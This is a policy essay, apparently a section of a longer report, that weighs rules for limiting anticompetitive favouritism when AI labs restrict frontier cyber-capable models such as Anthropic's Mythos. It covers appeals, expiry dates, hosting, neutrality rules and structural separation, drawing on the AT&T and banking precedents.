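A lab that vets customers can publish its criteria, tell rejected applicants why they failed, and let someone outside its sales team reconsider their applications. A start-up whose scanner competes with Claude Security could then find out whether it was rejected for security reasons or for something else.

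Anthropic has done part of this. In October 2026 it opened three levels of access for security work, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The criteria in its *Cyber Verification Program* include the kind of work an applicant does, whether Anthropic can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. They don't include whether the applicant competes with Anthropic. But the rules don't describe a way to appeal, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access after granting it.

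Allowing appeals adds little security risk, because the applicant stays locked out until it wins. Publishing the criteria helps criminals work out what to fake, though they could guess most of it. A lab could get round the rule by keeping its criteria vague or leaving a competitor's application in the queue. For outsiders to detect this, the lab would have to report approval rates and waiting times separately for firms that sell competing products. There may be only a dozen such firms, too few to rely on the statistics alone, so someone should also read the individual decisions.

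### Expiry dates

A lab that profits from a limit has little reason to hurry to remove it, but a limit with an end date lapses unless someone makes the case for it again.

In the invented example earlier, the lab gave up selling access once it had lost about 27% of those sales. For a model with a six-month lead, a complete ban would cause that loss in about seven weeks, so a ban that long could lead the lab to stop selling access.

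A limit with a fixed end date could expire before defenders are ready. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. In October, when it launched its Cyber Mission to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had still not reduced the risk enough. Whoever renews a limit should therefore have to show how many known flaws remain unpatched and why wider access would make things worse.

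Labs could evade an expiry date by releasing a new model. Anthropic has sold Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 only to vetted customers. Each was its newest model for two or three months at most, but by December a start-up that never passed the vetting had gone eight months without any of them. The expiry date should therefore apply to a capability, such as finding a certain class of flaw, and should not reset when the lab releases a new model. Outsiders could check whether the limit is out of date by trying the same tasks on models already on sale.

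### Transparency rules for restricted models

*The Inference Bottleneck* proposes three duties for a large lab that sells its best model only to some customers:

- It publishes its reason for the restriction in advance.
- It submits its choice of partners to an audit, and the partners must include everyone with a comparable legitimate need.
- It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them regularly.

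Regulators would presume that a lab doing all three was acting for safety. The paper concludes that Anthropic met these conditions with Project Glasswing in April 2026, partly because it included Google and Microsoft. That seems generous, because Anthropic added power and water companies two months later, so the first group can't have included everyone with a comparable need. Anthropic also made general release depend on strong safeguards, a condition that was hard for outsiders to check.

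These duties weaken security only slightly if the lab can give sensitive test results to the auditor privately. A lab could try to evade them by stating a purpose so broad that it justifies any exclusion. An auditor could spot this if the list of refused applicants included well-secured competitors while the lab gave access to less secure firms in other businesses.

### Hosting by another company

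A limit could also require a company other than the lab to run the model. Since 30 November 2026, vetted US public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). If the host also managed the queue of requests and kept the logs, the lab would find it harder to slow down or study a competitor's requests.

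Anthropic still decides who gets access, and access through other clouds is slower. Customers there wait about five business days after approval before they can use Mythos. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, can't yet support the human review of safety warnings that Anthropic normally requires, so vetted customers can use the programme there only if they have an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules. This disadvantages some customers, but for a reason unrelated to competition.

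Every extra host is another place where someone could steal the weights. Chips that keep a model encrypted while it runs reduce what the host's staff can see, but they don't stop customers from misusing the model. The hosts aren't neutral either, since the big cloud companies are also Anthropic's investors and competitors. A lab could also give hosts each new version late, and the delay would be visible in the release dates.

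### Equal price, speed and quality

Non-discrimination rules go further, because they govern how the lab treats its customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want to bar labs from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. They point out that American policymakers imposed such rules on railroads, and later on telegraph and telephone companies.

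*AI Neutrality*, by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, includes a draft law that would require a lab to treat similarly situated customers alike, including by giving them access to the same versions of a model. The lab's own products and the companies it has invested in would count as customers. For example, OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, so OpenAI could not favour Harvey over other legal-software firms. Labs could still charge more for faster service if they offered it to everyone.

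The draft would also stop labs from charging customers for switching models, using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it, or giving affiliates priority access to scarce chips. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had already given this kind of priority to an AI lab it had partnered with, over a start-up that also needed leading chips.

One objection is that a lab might have to sell to dangerous customers. Supporters reply that a hospital and a ransomware gang aren't similarly situated, and the draft exempts foreign adversaries and anyone the US government has identified as a security risk. The draft's exception for misuse needs rewording. Read literally, it says only that labs don't have to protect against malicious activity, but it presumably means that they may refuse service to protect against it.

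Some cases would remain doubtful however well the rule was worded. OpenAI's move to cut off Cursor, for example, could have been motivated by distrust of SpaceX, competition with Codex, or both. A regulator could let a lab suspend a customer at once but require it to justify the decision within two weeks. A lab that abused this power would build up a record of suspending mostly competitors and usually being overturned on review.

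Auditing service quality is harder. *The Inference Bottleneck* suggests sending identical requests through the lab's own app and its API at the same time, and repeating this for months. Enough repetition can overcome random variation. For example, if the difference in response time within a pair typically varies by 2 seconds, about 3,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect a hidden delay of a tenth of a second. Differences between the two products are harder to account for, because the app may have its own instructions, stored answers and search tools.

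The paper therefore allows a tolerance, and mentions 0.10 to 0.15 on its quality scale of 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the lab gave its own app an advantage of only about 0.03, which is within that tolerance. Supporters can reply that a gap too small to measure is probably too small to ruin a competitor. That is reasonable for differences in speed, and it is easy to see when a lab withholds a model version altogether.

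A neutrality rule could also backfire. *AI Neutrality* describes its rule as one for labs that offer an API to outsiders, so a lab might escape it by closing its API. Few labs would give up that much revenue today. But if a strict security limit had already ended most of a lab's sales of access, having to treat the remaining customers as well as its own business might lead the lab to stop selling access entirely.

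The legal prospects are poor for now. American antitrust law generally doesn't force even a monopolist to deal with competitors, and Brookings thought in March 2026 that Congress was unlikely to pass a new law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restrains large platforms in similar ways, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.

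### The same limit on the lab's own commercial use

The most direct remedy is to remove the exemption that gives the lab its advantage. The lab could still use the restricted model for research and safety testing, but could use it to serve paying customers only under the same conditions as outsiders.

Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, is an example of what this would change. On 21 August 2026, Anthropic let business customers run it on Mythos 5, while the same feature was "coming soon" to its partners' tools, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Two months later, other vetted firms could apply to offer managed services that use the restricted models, but Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products, such as a scanner that customers operate themselves. Anthropic was therefore selling a kind of product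 that a vetted start-up could not apply to build with those models.

Anthropic gave a security argument for launching its scanner. It wrote that the greatest danger comes from people who can steer the model directly, and that a customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes can do much less harm. This is a good argument for products that deliver only finished results, but it applies equally well to a competitor's scanner if the competitor is as careful.

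Under an equal limit, Anthropic would have had to wait until applications for similar products opened. In the meantime, its customers would have used a weaker scanner and missed some flaws. Slow licensing makes this loss of security worse.

A lab might evade the rule by labelling commercial work as research. It could also use the restricted model to train a smaller model for its product, then truthfully say that the product doesn't run on the restricted model, so the rule should also cover models trained on the restricted model's outputs. Inspectors could look for both kinds of evasion in the lab's internal logs, which record the team behind each request, but they would need the kind of access that embedded evaluators have only begun to get.

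### Separating the model from the businesses that use it

Structural separation forbids a company that supplies an input from also owning a business that uses it, so the supplier has no in-house business to favour. The United States has tried this in telephones and banking.

AT&T once ran most of the US telephone network, made the equipment and owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and government work. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that the free licensing produced a lasting increase in innovation by other firms in the industries AT&T had to avoid. The licensing had no noticeable effect in telecommunications, where AT&T kept its equipment maker, Western Electric, and was still both competitor and main customer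 to other firms.

The 1956 decree also kept AT&T out of the commercial computer business, although it had some of the best computer scientists in the world. As telephone exchanges turned into computers, regulators struggled to separate communications from data processing. They would have the same problem with AI, since ChatGPT is both a way to reach a model and an application.

A second decree, in 1982, made AT&T split off its local telephone companies in January 1984. The local companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and couldn't sell long-distance service themselves. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to roughly half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell too, though much of the drop came from cuts in the fees for using local networks.

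The decree also barred the local companies from making equipment and, at first, from selling information services. They had to ask a federal court for exceptions, and some waited years. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that voice mail was worth about $1.3 billion a year to consumers by 1994, and that rules separating it from telephone service had delayed it for much of the 1980s. Hausman had worked for telephone companies, but it is still true that a ban on combining two businesses also blocks products that need both.

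A 1956 law, which Congress widened in 1970, generally stops a company that controls a bank from also owning shops or factories. One reason is that such a bank might refuse loans to its sister companies' competitors, much as a lab might refuse its model to companies that compete with its other businesses. Some firms have avoided the ban by owning industrial banks, a special type chartered mostly in Utah. BMW owns one, and Walmart applied for one in 2005 but withdrew after fierce opposition. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2012 that closing such exemptions would probably have little effect on overall lending. That suggests the ban does little economic harm, although nobody can measure the products that combined firms might have invented.

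Banks also face a milder restriction that could suit AI better. A bank may generally lend no more than 10% of its capital to any one affiliate and 20% to all of them combined, and it must lend on market terms. A regulator could similarly cap the share of a lab's computing power that goes to its own downstream businesses.

Brookings opposes banning labs from building applications, because they bring unusual skills to areas such as coding. *The Inference Bottleneck* similarly calls separation a last resort, because a company can save money by making both models and applications. Claude Code supports both arguments, since Anthropic learns from its own tool what programmers need. The argument for letting labs own law firms or hospitals is much weaker, because a lab can learn a lot about legal work by selling software to lawyers. A narrow ban on owning such businesses would prevent the most drastic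 kind of takeover without restricting the labs' software products.

A lab could still get control without ownership. After OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders and license its technology, without buying the company. A lab could also take most of a law firm's profit through an exclusive contract. Regulators would have to look at who holds the shares, who receives the profits and who can dismiss the managers.

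### One model under two rules

Suppose a lab has a model that finds software flaws much better than anything on sale. Under rule A, the lab chooses its partners and uses the model internally as it likes. Under rule B, an outside body licenses defenders to use the model, and the lab's own security products face the same limit as everyone else's.

Suppose a well-secured start-up wants to build a scanner on the model. It would pay the lab $2 million a year for access but reduce the lab's profit from its own scanner by $5 million. The lab would be $3 million better off if it found a reason to refuse, which it could do under rule A but not under rule B.

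The rules also change the lab's incentive to shorten delays. Suppose the new model would add $10 million a month to the profits of the lab's scanner. Under rule A, the lab collects this while competitors wait, so it has no reason to speed up their approval. Under rule B, the lab must wait too and forgoes $10 million each month, so it will press for licensing to open quickly. Because it may press too hard, the licensing body shouldn't depend on the lab for money or technical judgment.

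The risk of criminals gaining access depends more on how many organisations have it than on who picked them. If each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of an account to criminals, the yearly chance of at least one break-in is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Rule B would probably license more defenders, so on these figures it is more dangerous unless it also requires better security. Cutting each organisation's risk to one in ten thousand would bring the figure for 2,000 back down to 18%. Anthropic's programme already requires users with Defense access to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which a thief can copy, by 15 December 2026.

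Rule A leaves attackers another way to find flaws, because the lab's scanner may be available to any business that pays, including one run by criminals. They could copy the public code of an open-source project, ask for a scan and receive a list of flaws to attack. Claude Security is meant only for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to verify. A competitor's scanner would carry the same risk, which is a good reason to apply the same checks to both.

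Wider licensing also helps defenders less than it might seem, because they already find flaws faster than they can fix them. Rule B would do more good if it gave priority to organisations that can write and install patches.

Such a limit would have to cover every lab with a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Its *Daybreak* programme combines its cyber models with its own product, Codex Security. Since June, OpenAI has also had a scheme for other security vendors to build on its tools (Telecompaper, *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*). If only Anthropic had to hold back its scanner, some customers would move to OpenAI's, and independent start-ups would gain little.

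Rule B is the better starting point, with one change. Products that give customers only finished results should be able to launch early, but the lab's product and its licensed competitors' products should become eligible on the same day. If criminals were already using an equally capable model, the licensing body could give the lab's scanner a head start of perhaps 30 days. After that, the lab would have to switch its scanner back to an older model unless competitors could apply too.
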